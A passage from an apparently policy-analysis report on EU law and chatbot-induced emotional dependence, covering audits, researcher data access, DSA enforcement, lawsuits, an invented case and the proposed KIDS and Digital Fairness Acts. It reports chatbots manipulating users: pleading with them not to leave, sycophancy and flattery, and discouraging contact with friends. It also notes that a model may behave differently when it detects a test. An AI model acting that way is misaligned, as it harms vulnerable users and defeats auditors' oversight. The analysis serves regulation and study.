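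The auditor would record how the chatbot handles quarrels and goodbyes, and whether this changes between the first week and the tenth. The number of conversations affects what the auditor can conclude. If none of 300 independent goodbyes produces a plea to stay, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Even if a chatbot answered just under 1% of goodbyes with a plea to stay, someone who says goodbye every evening would face a plea three or four times a year. Comparing two models takes more conversations. The auditor would need about 1,500 with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 5% to 3%.

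Simulated users also don't get lonelier, which limits what an audit can learn from them. A model playing a lonely person may write like a lonely character in a novel, and the chatbot may behave differently if it detects the test. The auditor therefore has to check the simulations against real conversations.

A random sample of users' real logs would include very few from dependent users. If 0.15% of users are dependent, a sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. Sampling from users whom a detector has flagged would be more efficient. With the hypothetical detector described in the previous section, 1,000 flagged users would include about 119 dependent users.

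That sample gives no information about the people the detector misses, who would be about one in 6,600 unflagged users. To find each of them, the auditor would have to go through the private chats of thousands of other people. A confidential survey of volunteers would be a much less intrusive way to estimate how many the detector misses.

The audit rules give the auditor access to the personal data it needs, but this doesn't mean its staff should browse people's conversations. Software on the provider's servers could remove names and classify the conversations. A few trained reviewers could then check the classifications by reading short excerpts, preferably from users who had agreed to this. The auditor would take away only the totals.

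Auditing a chatbot requires repeating tests after updates. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was fully live for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, so an auditor who tested ChatGPT two months later would have missed it. The European Commission's rules require samples to reflect relevant changes to the service, and the audit report must record a breach even if it lasted for only part of the year. The provider should therefore keep every released version in working order and run the same dependence tests on each. The auditor should keep some of the test conversations secret, or the provider could train the model to pass them.

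### What a test of replies can show

Researchers have already built tests that such an audit could use. INTIMA, which Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite released in 2025, contains 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours related to companionship. It classifies each reply as companionship-reinforcing, boundary-maintaining or neutral. All four models in the original study (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these results are a poor guide to current chatbots.

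Other tests cover narrower or harder situations. De Freitas and colleagues looked only at goodbyes, and OpenAI's test uses deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An auditor couldn't combine the scores, because each test defines a bad reply differently. Outsiders can run INTIMA on any model, but it examines replies to single prompts, so it would miss a chatbot that starts well and becomes more possessive over several weeks.

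The same reply can also be worrying in one conversation and fine in another. "I'm always here if you want to talk" could comfort someone on the night of a funeral, but it could also give Lena one more reason not to ring her sister. A test can penalise or allow the sentence, but it can't measure what the user does next.

A score can even rank models in the wrong order. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderate warmth increased attachment more than extreme warmth did, so a test that counted signs of warmth would have wrongly given the extremely warm version the worst score.

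A test of replies can therefore show that a chatbot pleads with users or flatters them, and that an update has reduced this behaviour. Showing that fewer people become dependent requires comparing users, which the provider could do by randomly assigning new accounts to the old or the changed model and surveying both groups for several months. The auditor could check the plan in advance and analyse the results itself.

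### Data for outside researchers

Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU or to assess whether a provider's mitigation measures are adequate. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and be able to keep the data secure. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

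A team studying dependence on ChatGPT could ask for records of, say, 100,000 accounts opened in the same month. The records could show how the share of emotional conversations changed, which model each person used, whether memory was on, and whether people deleted their accounts and came back. They wouldn't need to include any conversation text. If OpenAI had released a new model to some users earlier than others, the researchers could compare the two groups to get better evidence of whether the model affected dependence.

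The dispute over what the designation covers also affects these requests. If OpenAI's duties extend only to search, it could argue that data about other chats is unrelated to any systemic risk of the designated service. If that argument succeeded, researchers would lose access to the conversations in which dependence is most likely to develop.

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can use it without being vetted. On TikTok, this data includes public videos, comments and like counts. On ChatGPT, it includes little more than the descriptions of published custom GPTs and any conversations that users have made public. People probably publish funny or useful conversations, and hardly anyone would publish one in which they confided about a family quarrel. This route is therefore nearly useless for studying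 emotional dependence.

Giving researchers data hasn't worked smoothly for social media either. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission alleged that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data. Yet KPMG found no negative conclusions on Article 40 in that year's audits, though it cautioned that limited testing and ongoing investigations reduced the assurance the audits could give.

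### Studying private conversations

Researchers need ways to learn from private conversations without exposing the people who wrote them. There are three main options.

| Option | What researchers get | How it protects users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Totals and averages calculated by the provider | No outsider sees a conversation | Researchers depend on the provider's definitions |
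| Data donation | Full chat histories from volunteers | Users choose whether to take part | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Secure analysis room | Permission to analyse the original data inside a controlled system | Only checked results can leave | Users haven't agreed to it, and access may be slow |

Aggregate statistics are the least intrusive option and the easiest to publish regularly. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for heightened attachment is one example, but outsiders can't apply a different definition to the data behind it. Detailed tables can also make individuals identifiable. Suppose a small country has 300 users with signs of attachment. Dividing them by sex and six age groups leaves an average of 25 people per group, and dividing them again by month leaves about two. A provider would have to merge or withhold such small groups.

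Data donation gives researchers the whole conversation, including gradual changes that totals leave out. In the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, only just over half of participants shared their records. Those who refused may have had the most to hide, and donors could have deleted the worst parts before sharing. Consent is also incomplete, because Lena could donate her chats but her sister never agreed to appear in them.

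A secure room allows researchers to study all users, including those who would never volunteer. They could run their own classifier on millions of conversations without reading any of them, and a reviewer would check that the results identified nobody before releasing them. But conversations about health or sex are among the most strictly protected data in EU law, and many users would be upset to learn that strangers had analysed theirs, even automatically. It would also be better for an independent body to run the room, because a provider that controls the software and the queue can make awkward research very slow.

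The three options work best together. Researchers could use donated conversations to develop a classifier and measure its mistakes, run it on the full data in a secure room, and publish only the totals. They would still need to ask some users about their lives outside the chat, because conversations can be ambiguous. Lena's chat history would show that she had stopped mentioning her sister, which could mean they no longer spoke, or that they had made up and she had nothing left to complain about.

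## Proving a breach

If the Commission suspects that a chatbot provider has broken the DSA, it can use the provider's risk assessments, audit reports and internal data as evidence. It has to prove that the provider assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little to reduce it, but it does not have to prove that the chatbot injured any particular person, such as Lena, the invented user who lost touch with her sister.

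### What the Commission must show

Article 34 requires providers to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks "diligently". To prove a breach over emotional dependence, the Commission would have to show that dependence was a foreseeable risk of the service and that a diligent provider would have examined it more carefully. Under Article 35, it would have to show that the provider's measures were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. It can find a breach of either duty without showing intention or negligence, but it must show one of them to impose a fine.

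In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment alone. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It had also seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and had not properly examined whether its recommender system and paid influencers helped spread those products. The Commission issued separate preliminary findings on whether Temu had done enough to reduce the risk, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

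The Temu case was easier to prove than a chatbot case would be. An independent organisation bought chargers and baby toys on the site and tested them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and the Commission could compare that result with Temu's own estimate. No laboratory can test a conversation for dependence in the same way, so in a chatbot case the Commission would do better to criticise how the provider reached its risk rating than to argue that the rating was wrong.

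The Commission has already used that approach against Meta, over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many children use its services. The Center is a campaign group that favours strict enforcement, but its conclusion that providers can't rely only on their own judgements seems right. A chatbot provider that set aside published trials on warmth and agreement would similarly have to explain why.

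The DSA does not specify how certain the Commission must be to find a breach. In competition cases, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies, EU courts expect precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of any doubt. They would probably do the same here. This standard is demanding, but the Commission would have to meet it on whether the provider was diligent, which is much easier to prove from documents than why a user stopped seeing her friends.

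### Why an injured user has a harder case

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company's carelessness caused her injury. In a product-liability claim, she has to show that a defect in the product caused it. Lena would therefore have to persuade a court that she would have kept in touch with her sister if the chatbot had behaved differently. The company's lawyers would point out that she had moved to a new city, was homesick and was already quarrelling with her sister.

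Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who lose most of their friends in a year from 2% to 3%. Among a million users, that is 10,000 extra people, which would be very strong evidence of a systemic risk. But 30,000 users lost their friends in total, and 20,000 of them would have done so anyway. The chance that the chatbot was responsible in any one case is:

10,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 33%

A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a user with only these statistics would lose. She would need evidence about herself, such as chats in which the model discouraged her from calling people.

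Claimants can still win. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that the companies had appealed, so the verdict may not survive. California law helped the claimant because a defendant's conduct only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause.

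Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) linked the Los Angeles verdict to one in New Mexico the day before. The New Mexico case against Meta is the closer parallel to DSA enforcement because the state's attorney general brought it on the public's behalf and did not have to base it on one person's injuries.

The chatbot lawsuits have so far established less. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a US federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those for product liability. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

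Families have continued to sue OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. OpenAI mainly disputed causation, saying that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that she blames the chatbot's design. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits on 16 October, alleging negligence over a 15-year-old's death and harm to users' mental health.

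In another suit that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her medication from 400 milligrams a day to zero before she died. To establish causation, they have to connect the chatbot's replies to her decision, and her decision to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* noted in late October that no court had tested whether stopping the drug contributed to the death.

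Most of these suits involve a death or an acute crisis, which gives the court a definite event to explain. Someone who drifted away from friends over five months would have a weaker claim, smaller damages and more trouble finding a lawyer. The DSA fits this slower harm better, but its fines do not compensate the people harmed.

According to the legal scholar Steve Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act: summary and links*, it is still unclear whether Europeans can sue a provider directly for breaching the DSA. Consumer organisations have a firmer basis for suing, because Article 90 adds the DSA to the list of laws they can enforce through collective actions. Under Article 82, a national court can't contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, so a decision against a provider could help users who sue later, though they would still have to prove their own losses.

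The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised harm to psychological health. It lets courts presume a causal link in some technically complex cases. The directive could help a user diagnosed with depression, but probably not one who has only become lonelier.

### Powers, procedure and penalties

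The Commission can start collecting evidence before it opens formal proceedings. It has four main tools:

- **Information requests.** The Commission can demand documents, data and answers. Companies that fail to reply, or refuse an inspection, risk a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the advertising industry body EDAA's *Enforcement and Penalties under the EU Digital Services Act*.
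- **Interviews.** It can interview anyone with relevant information who consents, such as a former employee.
- **Inspections.** Officials can enter premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. Article 69, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, allows the police to help if the company resists. A national judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary.
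- **Access to algorithms.** The provider must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms on request. The word "testing" matters most for chatbots, because it covers the experiments in which a provider compares versions of its model.

These powers are much wider than an outside researcher's. But the Commission may use what it collects through information requests, interviews and inspections only for DSA purposes, so a family suing OpenAI can't expect to get its files.

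After opening proceedings, the Commission may issue preliminary findings. The company can then examine the file, with limits to protect confidential material, and reply. The final decision can rely only on objections that the company had a chance to answer. If the Commission's case were about late-night use, for example, it couldn't add an objection about the chatbot's memory in the final decision.

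The company can offer commitments to try to end the case, but these may cover only part of it. AliExpress, another online marketplace, settled several complaints this way and agreed to report to an independent monitoring trustee, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings on AliExpress's risk assessment and mitigation, which the commitments did not cover. It later fined the company over both.

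Without a settlement, the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the company must also submit an action plan, including an independent audit of whether it carries the plan out. The European Board for Digital Services has a month to comment, and the Commission then has another month to accept or reject the plan. If the company fails to comply, it can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

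The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The time limit alone is therefore unlikely to prevent a fine for a breach whose harm takes years to become visible.

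The Commission imposed its first three DSA fines between December 2025 and July 2026:

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Final decision | Total time | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 | 24 months | Transparency duties | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 | 19 months | Risk assessment | €200 million |
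| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | July 2026 | 28 months | Risk assessment and mitigation | €550 million |

Cases take about two years on average. The TikTok investigation has taken more than 33 months without a final decision, which suggests that harm to well-being is harder to prove than illegal products or missing information. Even at the average pace, a case opened against OpenAI in February 2027 would not end until early 2029, not counting any appeal. AliExpress plans to appeal its fine (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*), so the courts may decide how much proof Articles 34 and 35 require.

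### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about a chatbot could range from a single email expressing concern to a large experiment measuring effects on users' lives. The table lists types of evidence from easiest to hardest for the Commission to obtain.

| Evidence | Example | Breach it best supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge of the risk | A researcher's memo about users who try to quit and can't | Article 34, if the assessment omits it; also negligence or intention | The researcher may have been wrong |
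| Retention targets | A team's goal of bringing more users back each day | Article 34, if the assessment ignores it; Article 35, if it survives a clear warning | Nearly every company wants users to return |
| Ignored indicators | Records of reopened accounts that nobody analysed | Article 34 | They show poor analysis, not harm |
| Randomised product tests | A less agreeable model reduces failed attempts to quit, but the company drops it | Article 35 | The measured behaviour may not reflect well-being |
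| Changes in users' well-being | Users of one version lose more contact with friends than users of another | Article 35, and a higher fine for gravity | Rare harm requires a very large study |

A company's knowledge of a risk should leave a record. Article 41 of the European Union's regulation requires companies to have an independent compliance officer who can warn senior management about systemic risks. Management must review how the company handles those risks at least once a year. If the officer warned about dependence and the next assessment left it out, the company could hardly call the omission an oversight. The Commission used similar reasoning in December 2026, when it alleged that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram but failed to learn from experience, since the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments.

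Relying on internal warnings could also discourage companies from studying dependence. A provider with a team researching it will have worrying memos to hand over, while one without such a team will not. The Temu decision reduces this problem, because the Commission fined Temu for failing to gather specific evidence about its own service. To deter wilful ignorance, the Commission should treat a large provider's failure to do research as more serious than unfavourable findings.

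A retention target alone is fairly weak evidence of a breach, because a company that sells a translation tool also wants people to come back. The target is stronger evidence if staff knew that it rewarded replies that kept distressed users talking, or if the company rejected a safer model because fewer people returned.

Indicators that a provider ignored in its risk assessment are probably the best evidence for a first case. The Commission would only need to show that the provider had the data, that a competent assessment would have used it, and that the provider's assessment didn't. It has already alleged that TikTok ignored data on night-time use. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be data on users who delete and then reopen their accounts.

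The Commission needs evidence from randomised tests and users' well-being to prove that a safeguard doesn't work, or that a particular redesign would be proportionate. The more a remedy takes away from users who aren't dependent, the stronger this evidence should be.

### How large a test has to be

If the groups in a randomised test are too small, ordinary differences between people can hide a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none.

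For an outcome such as a loneliness score, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A difference of 0.1, about the size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks, gives:

n = 15.68 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570 people per group

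Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 6,300 participants per group, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 8,400 per group.

Those numbers are for a small change in the average user. Detecting a change in a rare harm takes far more people. If 0.15% of users become dependent on the current model and a redesign would reduce this to 0.10%, a test with a perfect measure of dependence would need about 78,000 people per group. With the imperfect detector from the section on design changes, it would need about 870,000, because most of the cases the detector flagged in both groups would be false alarms.

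A large provider could run even that test. The two groups together would be just under 1% of the 185.6 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search each month. The provider can assign accounts to different models automatically, and it already has the logs. It could send some people in each group a short survey asking whether they were seeing less of their friends. The ethical objection to giving people a more harmful version is weaker if the provider tests a new safeguard while introducing it gradually, and stops early if the results are clear.

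Outsiders would have to recruit all participants themselves. Paying 12,600 people $40 a week for four weeks would cost about $2 million, excluding staff and computing, and would only be enough to detect an average effect of 0.05. Outsiders also can't change ChatGPT's training, so they have to build their own chatbot or use an open model. According to Goutbeek, studying these harms in a clinical setting would also legally make the chatbot a medical device, which in practice blocks much of the research regulators need.

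The DSA gives the Commission no express power to order a new experiment. The Commission can demand the results of past experiments, which might tempt a provider to stop experimenting. But a provider with tens of millions of users would find it hard to argue that its main safeguard was effective if it had never tested that safeguard. After finding a breach, the Commission could also reject an action plan that contained no proper test.

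Company records can also matter to a single family. According to Martin, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 was in the control group from which TikTok withheld changes to its feed. His being in that group doesn't prove the changes would have saved him. For Article 35, it matters more whether the changes worked across the whole group.

### Likely defences

The science is disputed, which would be a good defence if a provider were accused of having made Europeans lonelier with ChatGPT. It is a weak defence to a claim under Article 34, because providers have to assess risks that are foreseeable but not yet proven. A company that thinks the studies are weak can say so in its assessment and explain what it did to find out more. The defence is stronger under Article 35, where a court might well find it disproportionate to require a much colder chatbot based on four-week trials.

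A provider may argue that people choose to use its chatbot. Most do, and the Commission should not treat enjoyment as a sign of dependence. The defence fails for users who have tried to stop and couldn't, and for design that works against a choice the user has just stated. When a chatbot responds manipulatively to a user's goodbye, for example, the provider can't cite the extra messages that follow as proof of free choice. But the defence is very strong for an adult who deliberately set up a romantic companion and has no wish to leave.

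A provider might argue that its chatbot helps more people than it harms. This argument fails under Article 34, because benefits to some users don't cancel harm to others. Under Article 35, it could defeat a broad remedy, such as making the chatbot colder for everyone, but not a narrow one, such as removing its pleas for users to stay.

A platform may argue that it took reasonable steps, and AliExpress used a version of this defence. It told Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, that it invests substantial resources in assessing and reducing risk. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports its complaint that the fine did not reflect improvements it had already made. The law firm concludes that platforms need robust evidence and meaningful metrics to show that their measures work. Spending and good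 intentions don't make a measure effective, though they may reduce a fine.

A chatbot provider with good data could still succeed with this last defence. If OpenAI showed in a properly randomised test that a new model had halved failed attempts to quit, the Commission would struggle to call its efforts unreasonable just because some users remained dependent. Article 35 requires measures to be effective but doesn't require them to eliminate the risk.

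### An invented case

Ostrel is an invented company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. Its general-purpose chatbot searches the web and has 60 million monthly search users in the EU, so the Commission designates it as a search engine. In its first assessment, in January 2028, Ostrel discusses "excessive use" in one paragraph. It rates the risk as low because only 0.5% of users spend more than four hours a day on the chatbot.

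Several users complain to their national regulators that they can't stop using it. Lena is one of them. The regulators pass the complaints to the Commission, which requests documents in March 2028 and opens proceedings in June. Ostrel hands over four things that its assessment did not mention:

- a 2027 memo in which a researcher warned that people who confided in the chatbot at night often deleted their accounts and came back;
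- a product team's target for the share of users who return within a day;
- monthly figures on reopened accounts, which nobody had analysed;
- a test of a less agreeable model.

In the test, Ostrel randomly gave a million accounts the usual model and another million a less agreeable model for eight weeks. In the first group, 4,000 people deleted their account and reopened it within a month, compared with 3,400 in the second. The difference of 600 is about seven times what chance alone would typically produce. Ostrel dropped the less agreeable model because daily returns fell by 2%. It had also surveyed 20,000 people in each group about loneliness and found no detectable difference.

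The Commission issues preliminary findings in May 2029. It alleges that Ostrel breached Article 34 by ignoring the memo, the reopened accounts and its own test. It also alleges that Ostrel breached Article 35, because its only safeguard was a break reminder that 96% of users dismissed. Ostrel replies that the science is unsettled, that its users are adults, and that the survey found no harm. It offers to make the reminder larger. The Commission refuses because nothing suggests that a larger reminder would work better.

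In June 2030, two years after opening the case, the Commission finds both breaches and fines Ostrel €150 million, a quarter of the €600 million maximum. It also requires an action plan with an independent audit. The plan must address the model's tendency to agree with users in training, or offer something that works at least as well, but the Commission does not order Ostrel to adopt the less agreeable model.

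Ostrel appeals, arguing first that the designation covers only search and that Lena's conversations involved no searches. The Commission answers that the same model writes the search results. If the return target applied only to private chat, that answer is weaker for the target than for the model's training. A court that rejected the Commission's answer could throw out most of the case.

If the court accepts that the chats are covered, the Article 34 finding should stand. Ostrel had the warning, the data and the test result, and used none of them. The court wouldn't need to decide how many people were dependent.

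The Article 35 finding would be the weakest part of the Commission's proof. Fewer people reopened their accounts with the less agreeable model, but some of those who stayed away may have moved to a warmer competitor and become just as dependent there. The survey can't resolve this, because a real improvement for 600 people in a million wouldn't show up in an average across 20,000. The Commission would need to know how the people who stayed away were doing a few months later, and Ostrel never asked them.

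## Laws aimed at companion chatbots and addictive features

Ostrel, the invented provider, had to assess emotional dependence only because the Commission had designated its chatbot, and the Commission then took two years to establish a breach. Lawmakers can instead regulate the product or the practice directly, for example by banning chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye. Such a rule can apply to an app from the day it launches, even if the app has only 50,000 users. In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç found that very few countries had proposed legislation on AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two laws that would apply to these companions, one for minors and one for consumers of any age.

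### The EU KIDS Act, a proposal for minors

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It will bind nobody until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* emphasises a limit on children under 15 opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. The rules for chatbots are in Article 14, which Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, examines in detail. Providers of chatbots that minors can use would have four main duties:

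- They must avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, they may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it.
- They must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring.
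- If the chatbot is part of a social network, video platform or game, it may not switch itself on or appear prominently. Providers may not encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

These duties apply to "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots", which the proposal defines separately. Roeingh thinks the definitions can cover both dedicated companion apps and general-purpose assistants, but finds it hard to predict which category a chatbot would fall into. This uncertainty has little legal significance because the duties are the same for both categories. A provider would gain nothing by calling its companion an assistant, and no regulator would have to decide whether the chatbot was a search engine. Whether a chatbot meets either definition matters more, since a homework tutor or a talking game character might meet neither.

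The duties also cover some adults, because they apply unless the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Lena, the invented 24-year-old, would therefore get the protected version until she passed an age check. But a provider could advertise a warmer chatbot as the reward for passing, and the people most drawn to that offer may be those it would harm most.

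Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 is narrower than her description, because it permits a friendly chatbot, and even a companion, unless the simulated relationship is likely to make children dependent.

### Whether a provider can test for dependence

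Roeingh's main criticism is that providers would have to predict effects that appear only over time. In one example, a companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Over months, such replies could lead the child to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

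The criticism is largely right about measuring dependence before release. A provider would have to give children a chatbot it suspected of being harmful and watch them for months, which few ethics committees would allow.

A provider can still test whether its chatbot behaves in ways that make dependence more likely, such as claiming to miss the user, describing itself as irreplaceable or discouraging contact with friends. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft for US legislators, restricts chatbots that behave in similar ways, by claiming feelings, simulating a personal relationship with the user or engaging in "companionship nudging", meaning prompts to come back for emotional support. An inspector could look for all three in test conversations without deciding whether any child was dependent.

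The list would miss a chatbot that never calls itself a friend but agrees with everything a child writes. Roeingh points out that agreeable, humanlike behaviour can come from the way developers train a model, and that Article 14 does not expressly address training. This omission may matter less because the duty covers the system's behaviour, whatever its cause. A provider whose model flattered children would have to retrain it or stop the flattery some other way. But a regulator could more easily demand this if the law also required the provider to disclose and assess its training objectives.

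The rule on memory is much easier to enforce. An inspector could use a test account to mention a quarrel on Monday and check whether the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday. The reason given in Recital 32, as Roeingh summarises it, is that memory lets a system gather sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. The privacy argument is strong, but memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The memory rule is the most precise duty in Article 14, but the evidence that it would prevent dependence is weaker than the evidence for a rule on warmth or agreement.

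The safety exception is sensible, because a chatbot with no record that a child wrote about suicide last night could miss an emergency today. But to use the exception, the provider must identify and store some of the most sensitive things children disclose. The words "by default" leave another gap, because many 14-year-olds would probably turn memory on if they could do so in the settings.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports putting companion and general-purpose chatbots under one set of rules. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants the protections to be clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable. Independent verification would matter a lot because providers would otherwise choose and grade their own tests for dependence.

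### Children's access and parents

Under the proposal, children under 13 generally could not hold accounts on the social networks it covers, but they could use a chatbot if a parent enabled and controlled it. In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members of the European Parliament had asked for a stricter rule, a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents gave permission.

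Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions how much parents can do. The article uses a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Of the generative AI users in that age group, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with it.

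The survey also found that 59% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire rightly warns against treating this result as a measure of addiction. Half of regular companion users felt negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. The figures are more useful as evidence about supervision. A parent who doesn't know that a child confides in a chatbot is unlikely to adjust its settings, so how well Article 14 works will depend mainly on what providers do.

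National authorities, the Commission and its AI Office would enforce the chatbot rules using their powers under the AI Act, while the DSA's enforcement system would cover social networks. Galissaire notes that the same feature could fall under several laws. If a 15-year-old became dependent on ChatGPT, the Commission could examine OpenAI's risk assessment under the DSA while a national AI authority examined the chatbot's behaviour under the KIDS Act. The proposal calls on the authorities to coordinate, and they would have to do this well to avoid giving OpenAI conflicting instructions.

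### The Digital Fairness Act, a proposal for all consumers

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reported the next day that the Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions. The rules would start to apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so companies probably won't have to comply before 2028.

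Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but the new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would cover both a companion app with 500 adult users and ChatGPT, which is outside Article 25 because the Commission designated it as a search engine.

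The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). This matters because sellers normally distort economic behaviour by getting people to buy something, whereas a chatbot's plea to stay may take up only the user's time. A regulator could then argue that a chatbot distorts a transactional decision when it answers "goodnight" with "before you go, I want to say one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues' finding that this line keeps people chatting would be good evidence.

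The draft's term "interface" seems better read as including the sentences a model writes, because the draft covers how a trader operates its interface as well as how it designs it, and the conversation is most of what a chatbot user sees. The company's best argument against this reading would be that an interface consists only of buttons and menus. The Commission could settle the question without a new law by adding to Annex I, which would list ten deceptive practices that are always unfair, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

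Sibony and colleagues welcome the draft's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not only from categories such as age or disability. But under the test quoted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a misfortune or circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement might qualify, but the homesickness of someone like Lena, who functions well at work, might not.

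According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" that can encourage compulsive use. It therefore applies to at least some chatbots used by adults, but it mainly requires companies to let users switch such features off.

An off switch works reasonably well for a streak or a message that invites the user back. One for agreeableness is much harder to imagine, because agreeableness affects every reply. Lena could turn off follow-up messages and still hear each evening that her sister was wrong. She would also have to realise that she needed the switch, and by then she would probably already be attached.

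The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group European Digital Rights (EDRi), finds that reasoning hard to accept. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure does not show what most users want. But people who want a feature could still turn it on, so concern for their experience is not a very convincing reason to leave it on by default.

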